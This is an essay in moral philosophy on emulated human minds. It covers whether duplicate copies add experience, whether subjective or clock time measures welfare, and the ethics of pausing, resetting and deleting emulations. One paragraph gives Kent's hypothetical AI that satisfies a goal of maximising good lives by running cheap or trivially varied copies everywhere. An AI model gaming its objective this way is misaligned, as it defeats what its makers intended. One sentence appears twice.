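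Bostrom's main argument for Duplication is moral. Suppose somebody is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so pain is no reason not to make it. The problem is larger if the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thinks quite likely, because chance would then have produced every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were also true, nobody could add any pain or pleasure to the universe, because every experience would already exist. Bostrom concludes that we should reject Unification.

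Bruno (2008), replying on a discussion list, calls this "wishful thinking". Wanting our actions to matter doesn't show that they do. Bostrom's second argument is less open to this complaint because it doesn't rely on anyone's moral hopes. In an infinite universe, some people measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang and get 3.1 degrees above absolute zero by a fluke, when the true figure is 2.7. We can trust our own reading of 2.7 because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. But if each possible experience exists only once, however many brains have it, wrong readings are as common as right ones and we learn nothing from the measurement. This argument does rely on a disputed way of reasoning about how typical our observations are.

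Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with a surgeon swapping matching pieces until all the matter from each brain is at the other end. He thought there was no point at which you would move from one end to the other, so you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom answers that there are two brains and two streams of experience at every stage, whichever brain we say has moved.

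Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions* states the additive view that, other things being equal, two independent runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one. The extra experience feels exactly the same as the original, but it adds to the total, just as a ward with two toothaches contains more pain than a ward with one.

Bostrom explains what "independent" means here by imagining a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious program. Somebody slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, then pulls the two halves apart. There is one stream of experience at the start and two at the end. The insulation must have made the difference, because the halves were already working separately before they were pulled apart. Without the insulation, if one half of a wire were blocked, the current would flow through the other half. With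 it, each half would continue its own calculation whatever happened to the other.

On the additive view, if the owner's engineers run each perfumer on two separate machines in case one fails, they double the amount of pain when she has a headache. This may not be true if the machines pool their results at every small step. Bostrom also accepts the stranger idea that a computer with unreliable parts that happens to run the program correctly might produce a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85 of one, which would feel no different to the person having it. These implications count against the additive view, but they still seem easier to accept than the idea that torturing someone is harmless if an exact duplicate of their brain state exists in another galaxy.

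### The same life, again and again

Someone can agree that there are fifty experiences and still deny that they matter fifty times as much. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, approaches the question through a choice about whom to save. Alice, Bob and a number of others are 21 years old and dying of a disease that has spared their brains. There is just time to scan them. Each could go on to live an equally good emulated life in a rich simulated world. Nobody outside would observe these lives or feel any effect from them. Even the chance events in each simulation come from the same stored list, so a repeated life would be identical to the last detail. Kent allows four options:

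- run Alice's life N times at once, on different computers
- run Alice's life N times in a row
- run N different people's lives at once
- run N different people's lives in a row

He finds no good reason to care whether the lives run together or in turn, as long as no disaster cuts the series short. Choosing between Alice and the others is harder. If a life has value V, N lives have value N × V, whoever lives them. Scanning one brain costs less than scanning many, so by this calculation the best choice is to scan only Alice, run her many times, and let Bob die.

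Kent describes two ways of resisting that conclusion. According to "replication futility", running Alice again adds nothing. According to "replication inferiority", it adds something, but less than running somebody else would. He doesn't claim to prove either, but he can't shake the intuition that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good to create than one with a billion different people. He also says he might be happy if someone promised him an extra year of life as an emulation, but his gratitude for further identical copies of that year would be "at best muted".

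An eleventh orange is worth less than the first because you are tired of oranges. This usual reason doesn't apply to Alice's extra lives, because she cannot tire of lives she does not remember, and no one else is watching who might tire of them. Fairness better explains the intuition that her extra lives are worth less, since it seems unjust to give Alice every life and Bob none. But fairness cannot support replication futility, because giving Alice all the lives is unfair only if each of them benefits somebody.

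Kent also finds a hint of support in Parfit, who noticed that if he divided into two people, their combined lives would be twice as long as the rest of his own. But Parfit judged division to be about as good as ordinary survival, which suggests he gave the extra years little weight. Kent admits that Parfit may not have been trying to settle how much those years count, since his aim was to show that division isn't like death.

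Kent imagines an artificial intelligence with instructions to create as many good human lives as possible. It would look for the good life that takes the fewest computing resources to emulate and run copies of it everywhere. If its makers told it that identical lives don't count separately, it would run trivially different versions of that life instead. To prevent this, the makers would need a way to measure how similar two lives are and a rule for how much that similarity reduces their combined value.

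Such a rule would be dangerous, because somebody could use it to argue that members of a group they dislike are much the same and so worth less. Kent urges caution and suggests that a sensible measure might treat any two people now alive as infinitely different. He is less confident about worker ants, cows and sheep.

The danger is smaller if variety affects the choice of whom to create but not how much anyone who already exists counts. A library with a thousand different novels is better than one with a thousand copies of one novel. Similarly, an owner with room for thirty people might do better to start thirty different scans than thirty copies of whoever is most cheerful. But once the perfumers are awake, each has her own headache, which hurts no less because she adds little variety to the town.

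### When the copies diverge

If fifty copies of an emulated perfumer all smelled the same samples in the same order, they would give the same answers, and the owner could have got those from one copy. The owner runs fifty because there are many samples to get through, so each copy gets different ones. From then on, no two copies are in the same state. Noise would probably make their states diverge even if the owner gave them the same work.

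This settles most of the argument about Unification, which applies only to brains in exactly the same state. Once one perfumer is smelling lavender and another is smelling tar, there are two experiences on any view. Suppose all fifty wake up to an identical half-hour before the first sample arrives, and each lives for 480 subjective hours in total. Under Unification, the shared half-hour counts once and the other 479.5 hours count fifty times, which gives 23,975.5 hours instead of 24,000, or about 0.1% less.

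Divergence between copies is a weaker reply to Kent. He argues that if an exact repetition adds nothing, a repetition in which one spot of color briefly changes shade must add almost nothing, because such a small change could hardly affect the value of a life. Somewhat larger differences should also add very little. Fifty women with the same memories, smelling different bottles in identical rooms, are still very similar, so perhaps forty-nine of them should count for less.

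This discount is unlikely to be large, though. An ordinary perfumer's working days are also much alike, but if she has a migraine on Monday and another on Tuesday, nobody thinks the second matters less because it resembles the first. The copies' days probably differ from one another about as much as fifty days in one person's career. A discount big enough to matter for the copies would also make the pains of everyone with a repetitive job count for less, which is close to what Kent warns against.

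### Fifty perfumers for a day

On the additive view, fifty copies that each live 20 subjective days count as 1,000 days of experience, or about 2.7 years. If the copies all received identical inputs and never diverged, they would count as 20 days under Unification, because there is only one stream of experience, and also under replication futility, because the other forty-nine copies add no value.

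On the additive view, a two-hour headache in fifty copies of the perfumer amounts to 100 hours of pain, and the owner has fifty times as much reason to prevent it as if only one copy were running. If a fault in the software that imitates her nose causes the headache, the owner should look for the fault before starting the copies, even if that takes a good deal of time. If identical copies count only once, there are just two hours of pain to prevent, and starting the other forty-nine copies does no further harm.

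Suppose that each perfumer spends half an hour with a scent she loves. The additive view counts 25 hours of pleasure, and the rival view counts half an hour. The additive view starts to look too generous in this case. An owner with enough hardware could run that half-hour a million times, delete each copy afterwards, and claim to have created 57 years of happiness, even though no copy ran for more than half an hour. Most people would think the calculation had gone wrong.

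But if the million copies spent the half-hour in agony, hardly anyone would say that one copy's agony was as bad as a million copies'. Kent's example includes only good lives, and his intuition is much less attractive when applied to bad ones. One could accept both reactions and hold that repeating a pain adds its full weight while repeating a pleasure adds little. This view is untidy, but it resembles the common view that preventing misery is more urgent than creating happiness. If it is true, an owner will find it harder to justify copying the perfumer, because her headaches would count in full for every copy and her extra pleasures would count for little.

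On the simple additive view, copying multiplies the good and the bad equally, so fifty copies of a good day are still good overall. But copying changes the risk. Some of fifty different people will probably like the work and others will not, whereas if the owner starts fifty copies of one person and has misjudged her, all fifty will probably have a bad time.

### One vote, many headaches

The amount of experience in the town can increase without increasing the number of people with rights. A perfumer running at twenty times normal speed has twenty times as much experience in a day as the storyteller, at least in subjective time. But she is still one person, and her right to refuse an unreasonable order is no stronger than his. Similarly, we don't think an ordinary person who lives to ninety has three times the rights of one who dies at thirty.

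There could also be fewer experiences than people. Bostrom leaves open the possibility that two people could share a single experience. If fifty perfumers running in lockstep did so, there might be one headache but fifty people with claims on the owner. Each could answer differently if asked a different question, so the owner would still need to ask each of them before doing anything to her. And even if unreliable hardware can produce 0.85 of an experience, it would be very odd to conclude that somebody had 0.85 of a right not to be tortured.

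Political rights raise a separate problem, because they give people power over others. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if people can copy themselves as software, population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. If anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, they write, society must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds. They suggest that the law might give copies made by illegal mass replication less political power than similar minds with a different origin, so that nobody gains by making them. They think this is compatible with equal moral status, which does not always require equal treatment.

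The town shows why the two kinds of rights need different rules. Suppose the residents vote on when the streets should go dark at night. If each resident had one vote, the 50 perfumers would have 63 per cent of the votes and the 29 other residents would have the rest. The owner could also change the result by starting more perfumers. Giving each scan one vote instead would be reasonable, but applying the same rule to painkillers, so that the 50 perfumers shared one dose, would be a bad mistake.

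### Subjective time and clock time

The figure of 1,000 days also depends on measuring in subjective time. In *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a matching moral principle that when an experience's duration matters in itself, its subjective duration is what counts. They stated the principle without arguing for it. By "subjective duration" they meant how much experience someone goes through, not how long it seems to take. A stimulant can make an afternoon seem longer without speeding up the brain's basic processes, whereas an emulation running at twenty times normal speed really goes through twenty times as much in the same afternoon.

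*Experiencing time, and pain* (2020), a blog essay, points out that prison sentences could differ greatly depending on whether they are measured by the clock or by subjective time. If a court sentenced the perfumer to four years by the clock while she ran at twenty times normal speed, she would experience eighty years in prison. If it sentenced her to four subjective years at that speed, she would be out in 73 days by the clock.

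The essay argues for subjective time on the principle that two experiences are equally good or bad if they feel exactly the same. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2020) starts from a similar intuition about pleasure. In his example, two people enjoy the same computer game, but the second plays on a computer running at half speed, after taking drugs that slow her brain to match. Her game takes twice as long, yet it doesn't seem twice as good. Pruss finds this puzzling because, if time consists of separate moments, she has had twice as many pleasant ones.

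In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen argues that we have no good reason to think subjective duration matters in itself. He first asks what makes one pain *feel* longer than another. The difference must lie in the experience itself, not in what the sufferer believes about its length, because someone who is in pain for six minutes and thinks it was five is no better off for the mistake. He then examines two theories of what that difference could be.

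One theory holds that time seems to slow down in an emergency because our thoughts speed up compared with the events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. Mogensen finds the theory plausible as psychology but sees no reason why faster thought should make pain worse. If your thoughts run faster while your tooth aches, and the ache is no more intense, he thinks you are no worse off.

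On the other theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it takes up more of them. There is some evidence for this, since people looking at a spinning disk in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films. But Mogensen asks why it should matter how many frames a pain is divided into. A mind with continuous experience would have no frames to count, and it could still be in more or less pain.

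He can think of one good reason why more frames might be worse. Perhaps each frame is a short burst of pain followed by a gap of unconsciousness, and a faster mind has shorter gaps, so pain fills more of each minute. But this limits how much difference speed can make. If the bursts lasted 10 milliseconds and the gaps 30, removing the gaps would make a minute of pain only four times as bad, however fast the mind ran. The minute would be worse because pain filled more clock time, so the explanation doesn't show that subjective time matters in itself.

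Many people are unmoved by this because of a thought experiment about simulation, which Mogensen tells as the story of Simone. Tiny probes record all the activity in her nervous system from birth to death. Afterwards, people use the recording to run her life again on a computer, sometimes in under an hour and sometimes over decades. Each simulated Simone has the same experiences and notices no difference. It seems obvious that their lives feel equally good, so clock time can't be what matters.

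Mogensen replies by imagining two much simpler minds. One feels a constant pain for one second, and the other feels the same pain for two. Neither remembers more than a few milliseconds. Every moment of the shorter pain exactly matches a moment of the longer one, so neither mind could ever tell which pain it was having. Yet the two-second pain is surely worse. If so, two experiences can be indistinguishable to those who have them without being equally bad, and we can't assume that the fast Simone and the slow one are equally well off. Mogensen also rejects the argument that the two Simones must be equally well off because their computers perform the same steps. The standard abstract model of computation leaves out how long each step takes, and he thinks this omission is a gap in the model rather than a fact about minds.

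The example of the two simple minds is good, but it works partly because nothing happens in them. The slow Simone has no more thoughts, heartbeats or moments of wishing the pain would stop than the fast one does. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Welfare and felt duration* suggests making the same point without any theory of computation, by imagining two identical brains going through the same physical events, one at twice the speed of the other.

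Another reader raises an objection about hardware in a comment on *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of his own article. Lowering a processor's clock speed makes the processor wait longer between steps but doesn't slow the signals inside it. These waits may matter no more than a period of unconsciousness would. If so, the slow Simone doesn't spend more time in pain, even by the clock, because all the extra time is waiting.

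Mogensen's argument is also limited because he writes mainly about pain, which is only part of what happens to the perfumer. In 20 subjective days she can learn a new family of scents, become fond of somebody, and start to miss home. An owner who takes three weeks of skilled work from her cannot defend this by saying they passed in a day. Subjective time seems the better measure for a human emulation, though nobody has fully explained why. If clock time were the right measure of suffering, putting someone through a subjective century of torture in an hour would be no worse than an ordinary hour of torture, which is very hard to believe.

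The table shows how the possible measures apply to the perfumers. The last two rows assume that the copies never diverge.

| What counts | The whole run | A two-hour headache | A half-hour pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy, in subjective time | 1,000 days | 100 hours | 25 hours |
| Every copy, in clock time | 50 days | 5 hours | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Identical copies once, in subjective time | 20 days | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
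| Identical copies once, in clock time | 1 day | 6 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

An owner who sides with Mogensen still can't ignore the top row. In his summary, Mogensen gives a 10 to 30 per cent chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally, and he says that his view isn't very stable. Suppose the owner gives subjective time a 20 per cent chance of being the right measure for the perfumers and clock time an 80 per cent chance. The weighted average is then 24 hours of headache, nearly five times the clock-time figure.

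### Living at another speed

Even if the perfumer's day is pleasant, her speed cuts her off from everybody else. If the owner pauses for a second mid-sentence, she waits for twenty. A voice pitched at 200 vibrations a second reaches her at 10, which is too low to hear, so the software would have to record what people said and play it back to her faster. If the owner takes four hours to answer her question, she waits more than three days. A friend outside who sleeps for eight hours is gone for nearly a week of her time.

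She would have the same trouble talking to people inside the town. The storyteller runs at normal speed, so the two seconds he takes to lift a glass would feel like forty to her. She could walk around him and study his face, but she couldn't have a conversation with him. The only people who run at her speed are the other copies of her, if the owner lets them meet.

This isolation is the reason for the right to run in real time, which Sandberg raised as a question and Gizmodo added to its list as "time-rate rights". *Random Rights Are Bad*, a reply on Overcoming Bias, objects to new rights of this kind. The better reason for choosing real time is that nearly everyone she might want to talk to or need help from runs at that speed. The right would look arbitrary if it rested only on the speed of biological brains. If most of the people she cared about ran at twenty times normal speed, she would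 need to run at that speed too.

So the right is best understood as a right to keep pace with other people, which an emulated person could give up. A scientist who wanted to finish a proof might choose to spend a year alone at high speed. The right would also protect people from being run too slowly. If an owner saved money by running a woman at a twentieth of normal speed, the woman's friends outside would age a year for every 18 days she experienced.

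Respecting this right would burden the owner of the town very little. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's estimate that doubling an emulation's speed takes about double the computing power but hardly any more memory. By that estimate, fifty perfumers at normal speed for 20 days would use about as much processing in total as they do at twenty times normal speed for one day. The owner would have to set aside the memory for longer and wait nearly three weeks for the results, but research on perfume is probably not urgent.

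High speed also makes it difficult for anyone to protect her. Suppose the law lets emulated people complain to an inspector, who must reply within 24 hours. That would serve an ordinary worker very well, but even if the perfumer complained on her first morning, the owner would delete her before the reply arrived.

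## Pausing, resetting and deletion

By the time the inspector replies to the perfumer's complaint, the owner has deleted all fifty copies of her but kept her scan. The inspector could order the owner to run the scan again. The woman who woke up would have the same trained sense of smell and the same childhood memories, but no memory of the complaint or the town. Whether this would save anyone depends on what the deleted perfumers lost.

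### Four ways to stop someone

| What the owner does | What the owner still has | What is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses her | Her latest state | Nothing, if somebody resumes her |
| Resets her and runs her again | An earlier state, now running | Everything since that state |
| Deletes her but keeps an older scan | The scan, not running | Everything since the scan, and any future of her own |
| Deletes her and every scan | Nothing | Everything |

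Pausing has a parallel in surgery. *killed by bad philosophy* describes a patient with an aneurysm deep in the brain, which is about to burst. To repair it, the surgeons propose to cool the patient to 10°C and stop the heart and blood flow for an hour. If the patient woke up with the same memories and character, nobody would say that the patient's wife had been a widow for an hour. A long pause can still do harm. If the owner pauses the storyteller for thirty years without asking him, the storyteller wakes up no older, but any friends he had outside the town may be dead.

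A reset is harder to tell apart from a deletion. Both discard the storyteller's latest state, and they differ only in whether somebody then starts an earlier one. Suppose the owner resets him to a state saved a month ago, but a power cut keeps it from running until an electrician comes. It seems odd that whether he has died or only forgotten a month should depend on whether she comes. But what a patient in a coma loses also depends on whether anyone manages to wake him. A saved state is therefore worth something to the storyteller only if somebody will run it.

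### What death takes away

Epicurus thought that death could not harm us, because while we exist we are not dead, and once we are dead there is nobody left to harm. Most philosophers who reject this say that death is bad for what it prevents. Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that someone who dies loses the good life they would otherwise have had, even though they never experience the loss. On this account, the owner cannot defend both the town and the deletions by pointing out how pleasant life there is, because the better the perfumer's life would have been, the more she loses when she is deleted.

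Deleting her takes away the future she would have had if the owner had let her go on. That loss is no smaller because the owner always planned to delete her that evening, just as a murderer takes no less from his victim by having planned the murder for months.

Jeff McMahan refined Nagel's idea in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). If death is bad only because of the future it takes away, it should be worst for a newborn, who has the most life ahead, yet many people think it is worse for a twenty-year-old. McMahan explains this with "time-relative interests". The strength of someone's interest in a future good depends on how good it is and on how closely their present mind is connected, through memory, intention and character, to the mind that will enjoy it. A newborn has hardly any such connections to its later life, while a twenty-year-old has many.

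The perfumer runs for only one day, but she has an adult's memories and plans, so she resembles the twenty-year-old, not the baby. If only mental connections mattered, a reset would be a much smaller loss than a deletion, because the storyteller who wakes up shares everything except the last month with the one who went to bed. McMahan thinks that we survive only if enough of the same brain does, so he might not count a restart from a saved file as the storyteller's own future.

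On another account, death is bad because it frustrates our desires. Bernard Williams, in a 1973 essay, concentrated on desires that give us a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. A wish for painkillers is different, because we want them only if we are going to be alive anyway. The perfumer arrives with all her original's reasons for living and picks up others during her twenty days, such as an idea for a scent that she has no time to make. Deletion frustrates all of these desires. A reset erases only those formed since the last reset, but the storyteller still wants things that take longer than a month, so he will go on failing to get them.

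The owner's choices are much easier to justify on the total view, which ranks outcomes by how much well-being they contain, whoever has it. If the owner deletes the perfumer and gives her run-time to an equally happy violinist, the total stays the same. Resetting the storyteller doesn't lower the total either, provided that next month is as enjoyable as this month would have been. But if the owner deletes the perfumer and leaves the machine idle, the world contains less happiness than it could have.

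This reasoning also applies to biological people. If it is sound, somebody could painlessly kill a happy hermit and have a happy baby instead, and the only possible objection would be that this upset other people. An owner who relies on the total view therefore has to accept being replaceable too. Peter Singer, who made the idea of replaceable beings well known, applied it to animals with no conception of their own future and argued that people with plans were different.

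### If there is a backup

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) explores the idea that the physics of the brain makes biological people impossible to copy exactly or to predict. A critic might ask whether he would then think it acceptable to "murder" an emulated person by deleting a file, which Aaronson calls possibly the most pressing objection to his project. He answers that he opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, "except possibly by their owner". He considers the destruction worse the more valuable the thing is, the longer it took to create and the harder it is to replace. He thinks this explains why murder is wrong, and also why it is wrong to hunt a species to extinction or burn a great library.

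Aaronson thinks that deleting the last copy of an emulated person is murder, and that the law should treat it as such, because society loses a unique store of knowledge and experience. But if other copies exist, someone can restore the deleted one from backup, so deleting it "seems at worst like property damage". He sees one advantage of this rule as being that nobody has to find out whether emulated people are conscious.

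By Aaronson's own standard, the owner who deleted the perfumers destroyed fifty different sets of thoughts, even though the scan is still in the archive. Restoring the scan would not bring back the idea for a scent that one of them had on her nineteenth day, because no file contains it. Each set of thoughts covers only twenty days, so on his scale the destruction is much smaller than a murder, but it is just as irreversible.

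Each set covers only twenty days, so on his scale the destruction is much smaller than a murder, but it is just as irreversible.

The comparison with property also leaves out the perfumer. If she is the owner's property, deleting her wrongs nobody, just as people wrong nobody by smashing their own pianos. In Aaronson's exception for thoughts destroyed "by their owner", the owner is presumably the person who thinks them. The storyteller could then erase his own month, but owning the hardware would not entitle anyone else to erase it. Because Aaronson's rule is based on the loss to society, it also gives little protection to people whom society has never met. If the owner deleted a resident who had no unusual knowledge, nobody outside the town would miss anything.

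*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), a blog post by Eric Schwitzgebel, considers backups from the point of view of someone who has one. Shriya, a conscious robot, pays for a backup every year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a five-month-old backup. To her it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. She will have to retake her knitting course, and she doesn't remember promising in July to give lectures in China. Schwitzgebel compares this to a video-game character returning to a save point. But if the last backup were ten years old, much more of her would be missing, and if it dated from when she was five, the result would be far closer to death. He suggests that death might then be a matter of degree.

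By that measure each perfumer has lost twenty days, less than Shriya lost. But Shriya's friends restored her, and she went back to her own house and possessions. The perfumer also has a backup, which only the owner can use. It stays in the archive until the owner needs her sense of smell again, and then the owner runs her for a day and deletes her.

Bradley and Saad take the opposing view in their story of Emma. Her makers delete whole copies of her during testing, and Bradley and Saad count these copies as distinct persons. They allow that someone might survive having their memory erased, but a deleted copy leaves nothing behind. By ordinary moral standards, destroying a person seriously wrongs them unless there is a special excuse, such as self-defence. Bradley and Saad think the company's most promising excuse is that it treats the Emmas so badly that going on would be worse for them than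 being destroyed, but the owner of a pleasant simulated town could not use that excuse.

Schwitzgebel also points out an argument for this view. If someone had started Shriya's March backup in a second body straight away, there would have been two Shriyas from March onwards, and the second would not be responsible for a crime the first committed in July. Starting the backup later hardly seems to change that. The same reasoning applies to loss. A second perfumer already living happily in another town would not console the one the owner was about to delete, so it is hard to see why a file that could be used to start a second perfumer should console her.

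How long the copy has been running probably matters too. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into five, each with all the earlier memories. They think killing one of the five ten minutes later seems less of a tragedy than killing a being who had never split. This is plausible if we ask what the world has lost, since four people carry on with the same skills and affections. But the one who dies may not have lost less, because she had as much to look forward to as the others. The perfumers are worse off than these five in both respects, because the owner deletes all of them.

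### Copies made for one task

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects employers to train one worker and then make many copies. Some copies, which he calls spurs, would split off from a main worker, spend a few hours on a task, and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Emma's makers do something similar when they let her break a problem into parts and give each to a copy that exists just long enough to solve it. The guide *Superintelligence 18* reports Bostrom's point that copying would be so cheap that people would often find it convenient to make a copy and later turn it off, which is "in a sense killing a person".

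Hanson thinks the end of a spur need be no worse than the end of a party that a guest knows she will forget. Suppose she takes a drug beforehand that will erase her memory of the evening. She still enjoys the party, and few people would say that somebody dies when she falls asleep. Similarly, the main worker goes on living after the spur ends, and misses only the afternoon that the spur experienced.

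The two cases differ physically. The guest's brain the next morning has developed from the brain that was at the party, and the guest may keep a mood, a bruise or a half-learned dance step. The main worker keeps nothing from the spur's afternoon except what the spur reported. Some people will think this difference is decisive, and others that it matters no more than whether a letter arrives by post or by fax. Even on the second view, the comparison supports the owner only if there is a main worker. A spur with two hours left can reasonably think, "She'll be at my daughter's wedding, and she is nearly me." A perfumer can't think this, because nobody with her memories will still be running when the day is over.

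The owner could change that by keeping one perfumer running in the town permanently and letting her decide when to split off copies for a day's work. Her copies would then resemble Hanson's spurs, although twenty days is a long time to lose. A reader of *Superintelligence 18* suggests merging one copy's memories into another's instead of deleting the copy, but doubts this is feasible. For the perfumers, it would mean giving one woman fifty sets of memories of the same day, which an owner who cannot reliably edit a mind could not do.

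Warning the perfumer that she will be deleted is kinder than deceiving her, but it does not make the deletion acceptable. If she knows that she has twenty days, she can skip the plans she would never finish and say goodbye to the other copies, so fewer of her desires will be frustrated. But a patient who learns that he has three weeks to live loses no less of his future than one who dies without warning, and he may spend those weeks in terror.

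Suppose instead that she doesn't mind. She might feel, after a long life, that she has done what she wanted to do. Her indifference would then deserve the same respect as an old man's decision to refuse an operation. Or she might believe that she will wake up again when someone next starts her scan. If that belief is false, she is calm because she misunderstands what is about to happen. Or the owner might have searched the archive for somebody who values her own life very little. In 2020, Schwitzgebel and Garza were especially worried that makers of artificial minds would be tempted to give them a desire to sacrifice themselves cheerfully. An owner can get much the same result by choosing the right scan.

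Hanson would object to judging these lives from outside. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he asks people who feel disturbed by their descendants' lives to look at them in detail from a typical resident's point of view, including what the residents enjoy and take pride in. That is good advice, and the owner can follow it by asking each perfumer on her last evening whether she would like to continue. A perfumer who doesn't mind stopping loses nothing by being asked. If the owner would rather not ask, that is some evidence that the owner expects her to say yes.

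### Ten years, a month at a time

The storyteller's resets raise the same questions over a much longer period. The table compares them with two other ways of erasing what somebody has lived through. In the table, the end of the storyteller's tenth year counts as the last reset.

| Case | Number of erasures | Erased each time | Erased in total | Most that anyone remembers of the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
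| The storyteller, reset monthly for ten years | 120 | 1 month | 10 years | 1 month |
| The storyteller, deleted once after ten continuous years | 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Fifty perfumers, deleted after one day | 50 | 20 days | 1,000 days | 20 days |

If each reset ends one person and starts another, the owner has killed 120 storytellers, more than twice the number of perfumers. Each could complain that he lost the rest of the ten years. The first lost 119 months, the second 118, and the last none, if the town was going to close that day anyway. These losses add up to 7,140 months, or 595 years, though one storyteller could have lived only ten years in that time. The sum is so large because it counts the same months many times. If the owner had spared the first storyteller, the other 119 would never have existed. So each man's complaint may be sound, but the total does not measure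 how much life the owner destroyed.

If he is one man throughout, he has lived for ten years and has severe amnesia. After surgeons removed part of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, he could form almost no lasting new memories for the remaining 55 years of his life. Nobody thinks he died every few minutes. But he could still learn some things, and he got better from day to day at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though he did not remember practising. The storyteller cannot improve even in that way, because a reset returns all of him to the saved state.

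Forgetting a single month might do him little harm. The harm grows if he forgets every month, because much of what people do in one month is valuable for what it leads to. He meets a neighbour in the first week and likes her by the fourth, but the friendship that would have made those weeks important never begins. Over ten years, he begins the same history of the town 120 times. The resets take away his memories of those years and prevent most of what he could have done with those memories.

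A storyteller who lives for ten years without interruption before being deleted may have finished the history, quarrelled with the neighbour and made up, and changed his mind about what he wants from life. He then loses everything at once, including a future he has had time to plan. The man who is reset still has a future, since the owner could stop resetting him tomorrow and he could go on living, though missing ten years of memories.

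So the single deletion is worse than any one reset, as long as he runs again after the reset. It is harder to say whether deletion is worse than the whole series of resets. Someone who mainly wants pleasant evenings might prefer an endless series of first months to ten years followed by nothing. But the storyteller wants lasting friends, and for a man like him ten continuous years seem the better life, even with a death at the end. The owner could avoid both evils by letting him live on without resetting or deleting him.

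### Whether a creator owes run-time

Keeping an emulated person running takes computing time, and an owner may ask why anyone should have to keep paying for it. Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss a robot with a human-like mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its maker decides to switch it off and spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. The robot protests, and the maker calls it ungrateful because it owes its whole life to its maker.

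The maker's best argument borrows from a defence of eating meat. A steer lives happily until the rancher kills it. The rancher would never have raised it without planning to kill it, and its life and death, taken together, were good for it. Similarly, the perfumer's twenty days came with a deletion at the end, and she would have had no days without it.

Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether the argument works for the steer, but they reject it for anyone with a human mind. They think the robot's case is closer to that of Ana and Vijay, who kill their nine-year-old son to save money for a boat. Those parents could also describe his life as a package, in which he got eight happy years on condition that they could stop paying whenever they liked. Writing down these terms before he was conceived would not justify killing him. He never agreed to them, and by his ninth birthday only his parents'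 preference connects the life he has had with the death they have planned. The owner is in the same position on the perfumer's last evening, having already given the perfumer a life and still able to choose not to end it.

Giving an emulated person good days does not make up for deleting that person either. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's example, in which he steals $1,000 from a colleague and points out that he had earlier supported a large pay rise for her. She is better off overall, but he has still wronged her. They add that a benefit to one person cannot make up for a wrong to another, so an owner who treats the fifty-first perfumer generously has not compensated the first fifty.

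Schwitzgebel and Garza say that anyone who buys such a being and starts it takes on duties similar to its maker's. Giving the being a fair start in the world is enough to meet these duties, so the owner need not pay for it forever. The perfumer could probably earn enough to pay for her own run-time within a few months if the owner let her sell her skill. A resident whose only talent was being pleasant company might need support for much longer, as some adult children do.

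It is unclear how long that support should last, because an emulated person need not grow old. Bradley and Saad suppose that Emma's mind works much less well after about a hundred subjective years, but nobody knows whether this would be true of real emulations. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that if a woman of eighty could expect ten more years and her artificial twin a thousand, destroying the twin would arguably be the greater tragedy. That does not show that the twin's maker must provide all thousand years. An ordinary human lifespan seems a reasonable minimum, since that is what the emulated person remembers expecting.

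Even this minimum would rule out the perfumer's day of work as the owner has arranged it. If each of the fifty copies were owed another forty years at normal speed, the owner would owe 2,000 years of run-time for less than three years of smelling. The owner would do much better to start one perfumer and wait. Some short, happy lives would then never happen, which a supporter of the total view would count as a loss. But deleting a perfumer ends someone who might have asked to stay, while a perfumer who is never started can't complain.

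### Storage, and who pays for it

An owner who cannot afford this might pause the perfumers instead of deleting them. Bostrom and Shulman recommend something similar for today's most advanced AI systems, in case they turn out to matter morally. Ideally, developers would save the full state of each running system when they stop it, so that somebody could later revive it and give it a better existence. They think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 per cent of the budget on this, which for the storyteller's ten years equals the cost of running him for about three and a half days.

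If saving every final state is too expensive, they suggest keeping enough information to reconstruct it. For an emulated person, this would mean the starting state, a record of all sensory input, and any random numbers the software used. But recovering a lost month from such a record requires running the emulation again, so the storyteller would have to relive the month, including its headaches.

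An owner who saved the storyteller at the end of every month, before resetting him, would have 120 storytellers in the archive after ten years, each remembering a different month. Nobody could join these months into a decade, because each began from the same evening and not from the end of the one before. If a saved person has a claim to be resumed, the owner would have 120 claims to meet, and meeting them would take far more resources than never resetting him.

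Saving someone is clearly better than deleting them, because it keeps open the possibility of a future. One reader of *Superintelligence 18* suggests that people might come to feel strongly that "he's dead" and "he's not running" are different things, but doesn't claim that this is likely. They are different only as long as somebody might run him. If Ana and Vijay had put their son into a perfect freezer and bought the boat, that would have been less terrible than killing him, but they would still have failed in their duty as parents, which required them at least to arrange for someone to wake him and look after him. An owner who stores the perfumers without such an arrangement has only postponed the duty to them.

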